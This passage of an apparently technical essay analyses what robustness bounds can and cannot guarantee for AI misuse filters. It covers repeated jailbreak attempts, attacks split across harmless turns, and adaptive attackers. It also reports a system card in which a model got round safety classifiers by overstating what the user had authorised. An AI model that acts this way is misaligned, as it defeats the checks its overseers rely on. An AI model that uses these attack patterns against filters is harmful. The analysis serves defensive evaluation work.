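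La Malfa and colleagues trained models to resist attacks spread over several turns, and included harmless conversations in the training. On the WildJailbreak test, the attack success rate against Google's Gemma 4 fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. If one conversation in a thousand were malicious, that would mean nearly 1,800 extra refusals for each attack prevented. The figure would be about 32 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 on the researchers' own test set, where attack success fell by 9.3 percentage points and refusals rose by only 0.3.

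## Many attempts and many turns

The bounds so far apply to a single round, in which the attacker makes one attempt and the classifier gives one answer. Real attackers can usually try again. They can also learn from the answers, or split an attack into several requests, so a low risk per round can still mean a high risk over a campaign.

### How small risks add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

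1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works one time in a thousand will succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts with probability 99.995%.

This assumes that all targets are equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that half of them are immune and each attempt on the others works with probability 0.002. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.001, but the attacker can never break more than half of the targets.

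| Attempts per target | Targets broken if all are equally vulnerable | Targets broken if half are immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 43.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 50.0% |

After 100 attempts the two cases look almost the same, so a tester who stops there can't tell which one applies. In general, if attempts on each target are independent,

average success of one attempt ≤ success within k attempts ≤ 1 − (1 − average)^k

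The lower bound is exact if attempts against each target either always succeed or always fail, and the upper bound is exact if all targets are equally vulnerable. If the average success rate per attempt is 4%, the upper limit OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 in its automated exercise, the average chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is between 4% and 98%.

Success rates seem to vary a great deal between real targets. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts fell much more slowly for most models, because a few prompts had tiny success rates. For example, ten attempts would leave 1 in 1,024 targets unbroken if every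 target had a success rate of 1/2, but 1 in 11 if success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the slow decline as a power law, proportional to the number of attempts raised to a negative power. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law and proposes a different distribution of success rates. The choice affects forecasts because success after many attempts depends on the hardest targets, and a tester who makes 100 attempts on each target has little chance of measuring success rates far below 1%.

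The same arithmetic applies to mistakes in grading. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 100 attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent the same requests repeatedly. The success rate was 100% when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model judged the answers. An informal manual review put it at 42%, so repetition alone probably gets some harmful answers.

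A defender can limit the number of attempts by closing the accounts of people who fail. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account closed, an attack with a success rate of 0.001 per attempt eventually works only 9% of the time. But an attacker with 50 accounts succeeds 99% of the time. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with Claude to three competing laboratories, which had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

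### Retrying against a randomized defense

Randomized defenses are especially vulnerable to repeated attempts, because an attacker who resends the same input gets a new random draw, whereas a deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time. If an input evades the defense half the time, an attacker who sends it ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 1/1,024, or about 99.9%. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after children who keep asking until they get what they want.

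One experiment tested repeated attempts against randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. One version drew new noise for every prediction, and the other always used the same noise. As the attacker repeated each image, accuracy fell with new noise but stayed flat with fixed noise. This happened even with 100 copies per vote, although using more copies made the answers more consistent.

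A fixed choice of classifier can be less safe than a random one if the attacker can change the input between attempts. In the two-classifier game, suppose the attacker wants a false alarm on one harmless point and doesn't know whether the defender uses f1 or f2. If the defender uses the same classifier every time, the attacker can move the point to +1 and then to −1, and one of the two attempts will work. If the defender tosses a coin each time, the probability that at least one of the two attempts works is 3/4. The fixed choice is better only against an attacker who keeps making the same move.

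Lucas and colleagues also argue that removing the randomness does not weaken a defense against a single strong attack. This was nearly true of two of the three defenses they tested. The third adds noise to an image, then uses an image-generating model to remove both the noise and any tampering. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise but 67% when the noise was always the same. Cycling through just three noise patterns restored it to 88%.

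### What the attacker learns from replies

An attacker who varies the input can also use the replies to locate the classifier's decision boundary. Gaikwad studies what happens when the system may decline to answer, for example by sending a transaction to manual review. Suppose a fraud filter accepts a transaction if its risk score, between 0 and 1, is below a threshold b, and the filter may decline to answer 30% of ordinary queries. It can decline queries at random, or decline exactly those with scores within δ of b.

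Against an attacker who knows b and wants the filter to accept a transaction just below it, declining near the boundary works much better than declining at random. If the filter declines at random, each try succeeds with probability 0.7, and at least one of five tries succeeds with probability 99.8%. If it declines everything in a band around b, no such try succeeds. In Gaikwad's simulations on two datasets, the attacker always won when the filter declined at random and never won when it declined near the boundary. An attacker who is content with a transaction just outside the band still gets through.

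An attacker who doesn't know b can learn about it from the same rule, because a refusal shows that b is close, whereas a random refusal reveals nothing about b. Gaikwad derives how many queries an attacker needs to copy a classifier to within an error rate of ε. In the rates below, d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the family of possible classifiers is.

| Refusals | Queries needed, up to constants and smaller factors | Conditions |
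|---|---|---|
| At random | d/ε | The least favorable distribution of inputs |
| Near the boundary | d × log(1/ε) | A regular boundary, and δ at most about ε |

With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, these come to roughly 1,000 and 66 queries if the constants are 1 and the logarithm is base 2. A regular boundary here means the attacker knows d directions along which the classifier's answer changes only once. For linear classifiers with bell-shaped or other log-concave data, the two rates are the same up to constants.

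The proofs do not fully support such a large gap. The fast method is a binary search along each direction, in which the attacker queries the midpoint of an interval and learns which half contains the boundary. A refusal only ends the search early. If refusals are random, an attacker can run the same search and resend any query that gets no answer. Gaikwad acknowledges this for a single threshold, but it seems to hold wherever the boundary is regular. The proof of the slow rate assumes that the attacker's queries land on the informative inputs only about as often as ordinary traffic does. The gap is therefore partly due to how freely each attacker can choose queries.

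The experiments are clearer evidence that detailed replies help attackers. Gaikwad trained copies of linear classifiers on seven tasks, with and without counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the nearest input that would have received the opposite answer. On census income data, a copy trained on 200 random queries disagreed with the original on 9.5% of cases without counterfactuals and 1.8% with them. Carefully chosen queries without counterfactuals gave 5.3%. But a counterfactual reveals much more than a refusal does. The line from an input to the nearest point on a linear boundary is perpendicular to that boundary, so one exact counterfactual is enough to reconstruct the boundary.

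A defender can choose between the two rules at random for each query to try to get both kinds of protection. By Gaikwad's formulas, if the defender picks each rule half the time, an attacker who knows the boundary succeeds after about three tries on average, and an attacker who is still learning it needs only about three times as many queries as when all refusals are near the boundary.

### Defenders who update

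Defenders can learn from repetition too. The usual measure of how well they learn is regret. Blum and Mansour define it in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* as the defender's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight.

An attacker can exploit a defender who updates predictably. Suppose the defender in the two-classifier game always switches to whichever classifier has done better so far, with a fixed rule for ties. An attacker who knows this rule can predict the next classifier and cause a risk of 1 in every round. Blum and Mansour show that every deterministic updating rule has this weakness. With N classifiers, an opponent who can set each round's losses freely can make the defender lose every round, although the defender would have lost at most one round in N by keeping the best single classifier throughout.

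The remedy is to randomize. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996), the defender draws each round's classifier from a mixture. As in Meunier and colleagues' algorithm, the defender then shifts weight away from the classifiers that would have done worse. Freund and Schapire prove that, whatever the attacker does,

average loss ≤ value of the game + average regret

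This holds because some fixed mixture of classifiers keeps the expected loss at or below the value in every round, and the defender does almost as well as that mixture. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard bound on the average regret over T rounds, given in *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024), is

√( ln N / (2T) )

With 100 classifiers and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.015. The version in Freund and Schapire's paper has a looser constant and gives 0.031. In the two-classifier game, the bound on the defender's average loss after 10,000 rounds is 0.006 above the value of 3/4. If the attacker never does anything more harmful than a0, the defender's average loss is at most 0.256, even if the defender doesn't know in advance that the attacker is weak.

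To achieve this, the defender needs to know after every round what loss each classifier would have had, including those it did not deploy. A spam filter's operator can calculate these losses only after finding out which messages were spam, and users may never report the spam that got through.

Similar guarantees are possible with less information in some games. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who protects a set of targets against a changing group of attackers. The defender knows the possible attackers' payoffs but sees only its own total payoff after each round. The defender's total regret still grows only with √T, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. The number and types of attackers may depend on what happened in earlier rounds, but must be fixed before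 the defender makes its random choice for the current round.

### Attackers who react to the past

Low regret means less when the attacker reacts to earlier rounds, because regret is calculated as if the attacks would have been the same whatever the defender had done. In the inspection game from earlier, a defender who inspects 26% of cases deters the attacker and loses 0.052 per case. If the defender never inspected, the attacker would attack every time, and the loss would be 1 per case. But the regret calculation would hold the record of no attacks fixed and give never inspecting a loss of zero, so minimizing regret would push the defender to give up a successful deterrent.

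*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an extreme example. The attacker does nothing in the first round. If the defender's first choice was a particular action, the attacker causes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the defender does. Otherwise, the attacker never causes any loss. A defender who starts with the wrong action loses every round after the first but has a regret of 0, because no other action would have helped in those rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that this kind of regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

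Arora and colleagues instead propose policy regret, which compares the defender's loss with the loss it would have had if it had made one fixed choice throughout and the attacker had reacted to that choice from the start. They show by example that no defender can guarantee low policy regret against every attacker, because a single early move can have permanent consequences.

The defender can do better if the attacker reacts only to the last m rounds. The defender can then keep each choice for a block of more than m rounds and update only between blocks. After the first m rounds of a block, the attacker is reacting only to the current choice, so the average loss over a long block is close to the average loss from keeping that choice permanently. Updating less often slows learning. For a finite list of choices, halving the bound on average policy regret takes about eight times as many rounds,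 while halving the bound on ordinary regret takes four times as many.

Freund and Schapire's upper bound still holds when the attacker remembers everything. In a zero-sum game with the same table of risks every round, the defender's average loss is at most the value plus the average regret. But the defender loses the assurance that no fixed choice would have done much better.

### Requests that are harmless one at a time

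An attacker can also spread one attack over several turns of a conversation. For example, someone might ask a language model how a company formats its email addresses, then ask who works in its finance department, and then request a polite message about an unpaid invoice. Each request is ordinary, but together the answers could be used for fraud.

La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defense that looks only at the current request cannot always be both perfectly safe and useful. Suppose the same request can come up in two conversations, one where an answer helps a harmless user and one where it completes an attack. A defense without memory has to answer with the same probability p in both. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least p, so perfect safety requires p to be 0, and the harmless user never gets an answer. If every useful conversation contains a request like this, every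 perfectly safe defense without memory is useless.

Giving the defense a fixed-size window of recent requests doesn't solve the problem. The two conversations could differ only in their first request, and the attacker can add ordinary requests until the first one is outside the window. The proof excludes the model's earlier answers from the window because a defense could use them to store information about requests that are no longer in it.

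The running summary in La Malfa and colleagues' best safe defense avoids this limit because it can keep relevant information however long ago it appeared. The defense is safe because it answers a request only when the summary shows that answering cannot cause harm if only refusals follow, and only refusals follow the last request it answers.

This argument assumes that a conversation of only refusals is harmless. For the defense to also be useful, harmless users must not need answers at risky points, and users the defense cannot distinguish must be able to benefit from the same answer.

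The summary may need a huge number of states. Suppose an attack needs m pieces of information, which the attacker can request in any order. The defense has to know exactly which pieces the attacker has already requested. If its summary were the same for two different sets of pieces, some further requests would complete the attack after one set but not the other, and the defense could not tell which. There are 2^m possible sets, so the summary needs at least 2^m states, which is more than a million for 20 pieces.

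The summary is easy to store, however, because 20 yes-or-no entries can record any of these states. Recognizing which combinations are dangerous can be much harder. If the defense has kept 20 earlier items and can only query a black box to learn whether a given combination is harmful, it may have to check all 2^20 combinations for each new request. If adding information never makes a harmful combination harmless, a single check of all the items together is enough.

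A monitor that learns the dangerous combination from examples can also be accurate on average without being reliable against an attacker. Suppose one unknown subset of 20 known pieces is dangerous. By La Malfa and colleagues' bound, about 1,700 labeled conversations are enough to learn a rule that errs on at most 1% of similar conversations, with 95% confidence. But an attacker can seek out the conversations on which the rule fails. La Malfa and colleagues give an example in which a monitor's average error is arbitrarily low and the attacker still succeeds every time.

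Ruling out such failures can take far more data. If the dangerous combination is an unknown set of five pieces out of 100, and each test conversation can contain at most ten pieces, identifying it with 95% reliability takes at least 284,000 tests in the worst case. A defender who has to guarantee safety with far fewer tests must refuse most of the harmless combinations too.

For an imperfect monitor, the chance of failure in a conversation is at most the number of turns times the monitor's worst-case miss rate, which is its highest probability of a miss on any single dangerous conversation, not an average. A worst-case miss rate of 0.1% over 50 turns gives a limit of 5%. If a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same conversation, its worst-case miss rate is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useful only if the monitor is perfect or randomizes independently at each turn. Even then, the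 limit applies only to one conversation, and an attacker can start more of them.

La Malfa and colleagues show that a coordinated group of attackers is no more dangerous than a single attacker if the defender sees all of the group's requests as one conversation. But if the requests come from accounts that the defender has not linked, the separate summary for each account may never contain enough pieces to reveal the attack.

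## What a bound guarantees about a deployed system

A certificate or a minimax calculation describes a mathematical model of a classifier and its attackers. To apply it to a system that people actually use, the analyst needs several further assumptions. Suppose an analyst has shown that no attack in the attack set raises the risk above B. The error rate in real use is then at most B, provided that

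1. every real attack lies in the attack set,
2. live data resemble the data in the analysis,
3. the loss measures the harm that matters,
4. the system in use is the one the analyst studied, and
5. B comes from a proof and not from a search that found nothing worse.

Small departures from the first two conditions do limited damage. Let u be the share of live cases in which the attacker does something outside the attack set. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the live data and the analyzed data assign to any group of cases. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, then

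live risk ≤ B + u + d

Each case outside the attack set adds a loss of at most 1, and switching to the live data can raise the average worst-case loss by at most d. The live risk is therefore at most B + u + d, which is 10% when B = 5%, u = 2% and d = 3%. The other three conditions have no such correction.

Attackers influence both u and d, so neither is guaranteed to stay small. If a method outside the attack set works and other attackers learn of it, u can rise from almost 0 to almost 1 among attackers within days.

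### Attacks outside the attack set

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies a language model that monitors network traffic. The system turns measurements of a connection, such as port numbers and packet sizes, into text, and the model labels the connection as normal or as a type of attack. Li uses randomized smoothing but adds noise only to the measurements that a remote attacker can set directly, which are 14 of the 25 in CIC-IDS-2018, one of the study's three datasets.

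The certificate covers changes up to a certain Euclidean size. The attacks it is supposed to stop, taken from an earlier study by Li, can shift each of the 14 measurements by up to 0.05 on a rescaled range. Shifting all of them by 0.05 moves the connection a distance of 0.05 × √14 = 0.187, so a certificate with a radius of 0.05 does not cover an attack with a limit of 0.05 per measurement. Li points out this mismatch and also reports certified accuracy at the larger radius that covers the attack.

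| Traffic collection | Language model | Certified at radius 0.05 | Radius that covers the attack | Certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 76.2% | 0.187 | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 0.187 | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 81.7% | 0.250 | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0.250 | 100% |

The earlier study also allows shifts of 0.15 and 0.30. At the noise level used for this table, 200 noisy copies limit the certified radius to about 0.46, but a shift of 0.15 in each of 14 measurements requires a radius of 0.56. No connection can therefore be certified against the stronger attacks at this setting.

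Even at the larger radius, the certificate does not cover some very simple attacks. Several of the 14 measurements are flags with a value of 0 or 1, so switching one moves the connection a distance of 1, more than twice the largest possible radius. Li calls the certificate conservative for flags because an attacker within the radius cannot switch one, but a real attacker can go outside it. The certificate for CIC-IDS-2018 also treats the average gap between packets as fixed, although an attacker can change it by sending packets more slowly.

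In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) define the scope of their defense by what the attacker knows. The defense inserts punctuation marks at certain positions in a user's prompt before the language model reads it, which disrupts jailbreaks that depend on exact wording. An evolutionary search chose the positions and marks. Across 33 models and 22 kinds of jailbreak, the most common score for compliance with a harmful request fell from 10 to 2 on a 0-to-10 scale.

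One study of a defense that changes prompts according to a rule distinguishes attackers who don't know about any defense, attackers who know that one exists, and attackers who know the exact rule. Its tests replay fixed jailbreaks, so the results apply only to the first group. The study explicitly claims no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule. The rule always changes a given prompt in the same way, so that attacker can work out exactly what the model will receive and revise the prompt until it succeeds. Adaptive attackers of this kind broke most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested.

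Sometimes the analysis omits an opponent altogether. The attack set for a misuse filter usually contains inputs a user might type. But in its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports rare cases in which its model Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The model was trying to finish the user's task. These cases and some related ones made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

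To check this condition, a developer can let outsiders attack the system by any method they like, then check whether each successful attack falls within the attack set. If one falls outside, the set is too small. If an attack within the set succeeds against an input with a certificate, either the proof is wrong or the running system differs from the one in the proof.

### Live data that differ from the test data

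Li also tested a model on a different traffic collection from the one it was trained on. On the three categories the collections share, it was right exactly a third of the time, as it would be if it gave the same answer to every input. It never abstained, so even its wrong answers received certificates, which show that an answer is stable but not that it is correct.

Overall certified accuracy can also change when only the mix of traffic changes. Li tested 40 connections from each category, so normal traffic made up only a quarter of the CIC-IDS-2018 sample. LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy was 76% overall and averaged 82% on the three malicious categories, which implies about 59% on normal traffic. On a network where nearly all traffic is normal, the overall figure would be close to 59%, even if each connection looked just like those in the test.

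Attackers can also choose which kind of attack to start from. On RT-IoT2022, the third collection, certified accuracy ranged from 18% for one category to 100% for another, even after extra training made the models much more stable. An attacker with a choice will use the category at 18%. An average over malicious categories holds only if attackers keep to the mix in the test data, so the lowest figure for any category is a safer guide.

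Some checks are easy to run. Li looked for duplicate records, which can make a test too easy, and found 22 among the 160 connections in the CIC-IDS-2018 sample. Removing them changed certified accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. An operator can also label a random sample of live cases and compare the results with those from the test, although this works poorly when harmful cases are rare.

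### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, about 9%, are harmful.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, known as the base rate. The last column below uses the 0.05% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for its filter in live traffic, but the detection rate is still an assumed 95%.

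| Harmful requests | Share of flagged requests that are harmful, with 1% false alarms | The same with 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 65.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 16.0% |

Many test sets contain about as many harmful requests as harmless ones, as in the first row. A developer who sees that 99% of flags are correct in such a test could find that a much lower share are correct after deployment, even though the detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed.

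False alarms can also hide a successful attack. If a new jailbreak cuts detection from 95% to 50%, the filter flags 1,049 requests instead of 1,094, a drop small enough to pass for ordinary variation. The filter now passes 98,951 requests, 50 of them harmful, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 of these at random has only a 40% chance of seeing even one harmful request. Sending known attacks through the live filter reveals the drop much faster, but only if they include something like the new jailbreak.

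A change in the number of flags is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a very broad biology filter so that it could release the model sooner. In August it rewrote the filter's rules in detail to allow harmless uses, which cut the number of blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In the worked example, an 85% cut would remove 930 flags. All 930 could be false alarms, in which case the filter would still catch 95 harmful requests, but they could also include all 95. The developer has to measure detection separately to find out how many harmful requests the filter still catches.

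### Losses that leave out the real harm

In the worked example, the filter makes 1,004 mistakes per 100,000 requests: 999 false alarms and 5 misses. A filter that flags nothing, like f0, makes only 100, so switching the filter off would cut the error rate about tenfold. But the filter catches 95 harmful requests while raising 999 false alarms, so it is worth having only if letting a harmful request through is more than about 10.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Almost everyone would accept a much higher ratio for a request that could help someone build a weapon. A bound on the unweighted error rate is therefore nearly useless here.

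Harmful requests also differ in how much harm they could lead to. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its filter, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. An error rate would count the bypass as one successful attack, which does not help settle a disagreement about how much harm it could do.

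Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0 to 4 and depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easy it is to find.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one jailbreak at level 4 counts as much as 125 at level 1, so a filter could have a very low error rate and still allow most of the possible harm.

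The severity of a jailbreak can change even if the model stays the same. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today it would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A loss based on these severity scores therefore needs regular updates.

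The loss in AlcaTRAz, for example, leaves out harm to ordinary users. A response that doesn't answer the question scores 0, the best possible for safety, so a defense that garbled every prompt could get a perfect score. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture attacks that make a system unavailable. Their search for the best rule accounted for helpfulness only by limiting how much punctuation the rule could add. They then tested helpfulness separately on short, harmless questions, and the average score fell only from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10. The results could be different for longer conversations.

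A language model assigned all these scores. On a sample that five people had also rated, its scores differed from the human consensus by 1.42 points on average. Comparing automatic scores with human ratings is a good check on a loss, but for dangerous technical material the raters also have to be able to tell whether the answer would work.

### Systems that change after the analysis

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and restored access on July 1 with a retrained filter. The new filter blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Retraining changed both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so any bound on the original filter was out of date. The rewritten biology filter followed in August.

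The system's safety also depends on its other parts. When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A bound on how often harmful requests reach Fable 5 does not cover how Opus 4.8 responds to the requests it receives instead. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so testing that model without the safeguards would not show a customer how safe either product is.

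A more basic problem with Li's defense is that its certificate applies to a smoothed classifier, which runs the language model on about 200 noisy copies of each connection. Li says this rules out real-time use. An operator who needs instant answers could run the model once per connection, but that would be a different classifier, with no certificate.

Certifying a test sample again after an update is much easier. In Li's experiments, it took one or two hours on a single graphics processor for each model and traffic collection. A developer could do this after every change to the model and record which version of every component each result applies to. But the attacks should be run on the complete system, including any fallback model, because testing the parts separately can miss failures in how they work together.

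### Proofs, searches and current claims about filters

A result presented as a proof can be partly an estimate. Li's certificates, like other smoothing certificates, each have up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The 76% figure for LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018 is based on 160 connections, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 82%. A proof can also contain a mistake. For example, the jailbreak certificate of Cheng and colleagues used the wrong threshold. One way to find such errors is to check the theorem by hand on a tiny case.

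Attack tests tend to make a classifier look more robust than proofs do. When Li attacked two of the smoothed classifiers with changes designed to fool a different model, at least 91% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. The certified accuracies for the same classifiers were between 59% and 82%. The certified figures are lower partly because they are shares of all answers, including those that were wrong before the attack. Li treats the attacks as a consistency check, not as evidence that the certificate is valid.

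Public claims about the filters on leading models are almost all based on searches for attacks. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic reported in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In its September system card, it also reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its scale.

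Outside testers have begun to measure the strength of a model's defenses by the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, describes a test of four models under identical conditions, which measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. A successful $300 attack proves that the cheapest attack costs at most $300. The test sets no lower limit on the cost of attacking the two models that withstood it.

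| Statement | Kind of evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Test of one technique | An estimate for that technique only |
| No universal jailbreak found in thousands of hours | Failed search | No upper bound on risk |
| No evidence of a critical jailbreak | Failed search | No upper bound on severity |
| Two models failed for under $300 | Successful attacks | An upper bound on the cost of the cheapest attack |
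| Two models held in the same test | Failed search | No lower bound on the cost of an attack |

No entry in the table is an upper bound on the risk of a deployed filter. Anthropic doesn't claim to have such a bound, and says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. That judgment is unproven, but it fits the record so far.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. In November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The quoted passage gives no miss rate or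 threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell. But Anthropic evidently takes the test result seriously, since it gave up revenue because of it.

A safety case is one way to combine such different kinds of evidence. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with every assumption written down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section laid out much like this, though it is about models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, not misuse filters. The section divides the argument into eight claims, several of which use words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely" instead of numbers. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", the counterpart of the condition that every real attack lies in the attack set. Stating this assumption as a separate claim means the developer has to defend it. In a similar argument about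 a filter, a certificate could support one claim, but the others would still need evidence from tests and monitoring.

### Where bounds are most useful

Bounds can show that a target is impossible before anyone spends money trying to reach it. Anthropic's filter blocks requests that the company calls high-risk dual use, such as writing code to exploit a vulnerability. Both criminals and security professionals under contract do this work. Anthropic notes that the difference lies in who is asking and what they have permission to do, which the text of a request may not reveal.

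Suppose criminals word their requests exactly as professionals do. As with the harmful and harmless points that the attacker moves to 0, the filter has to treat the two groups alike, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate on these requests add up to 1. A developer who wants to stop 95% of the criminals has to refuse 95% of the professionals too, and more training won't change that while the filter sees only the text. To avoid this tradeoff, the developer has to give the system more information. For example, Anthropic blocks these requests on Fable and lets organizations apply through a verification program for access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

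Bounds from successful attacks are also useful because they require fewer assumptions. A tester who breaks the live system has shown that the attack works against all its components together. The only question left is how much the harm matters, which Anthropic and the US government had to work out in June. An upper bound depends on all five conditions, so it is much harder to show that a filter is strong than to show that it is weak.

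A developer can use an upper bound on a filter's miss rate to work out how many harmful requests its other safeguards must stop. Anthropic combines its filters with safety training for the model, access controls and monitoring after the fact. Suppose a developer has proved that a filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests, and expects 100,000 of them a year, so up to 5,000 will get through. If the developer can tolerate only 50, the other safeguards have to stop 99% of those 5,000.

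If the two safeguards fail independently, a second safeguard that misses 1% of harmful requests would reduce the 5,000 that get past the filter to 50. But the second safeguard misses up to 1,000 of the 100,000 requests, and the filter could miss all of those too. An attacker who looks for requests that beat both will make this overlap as large as possible. Without knowing how the failures overlap, the developer can guarantee a total of at most 50 only if the second safeguard misses at most 0.05% of all harmful requests, which is 20 times stricter than 1%.
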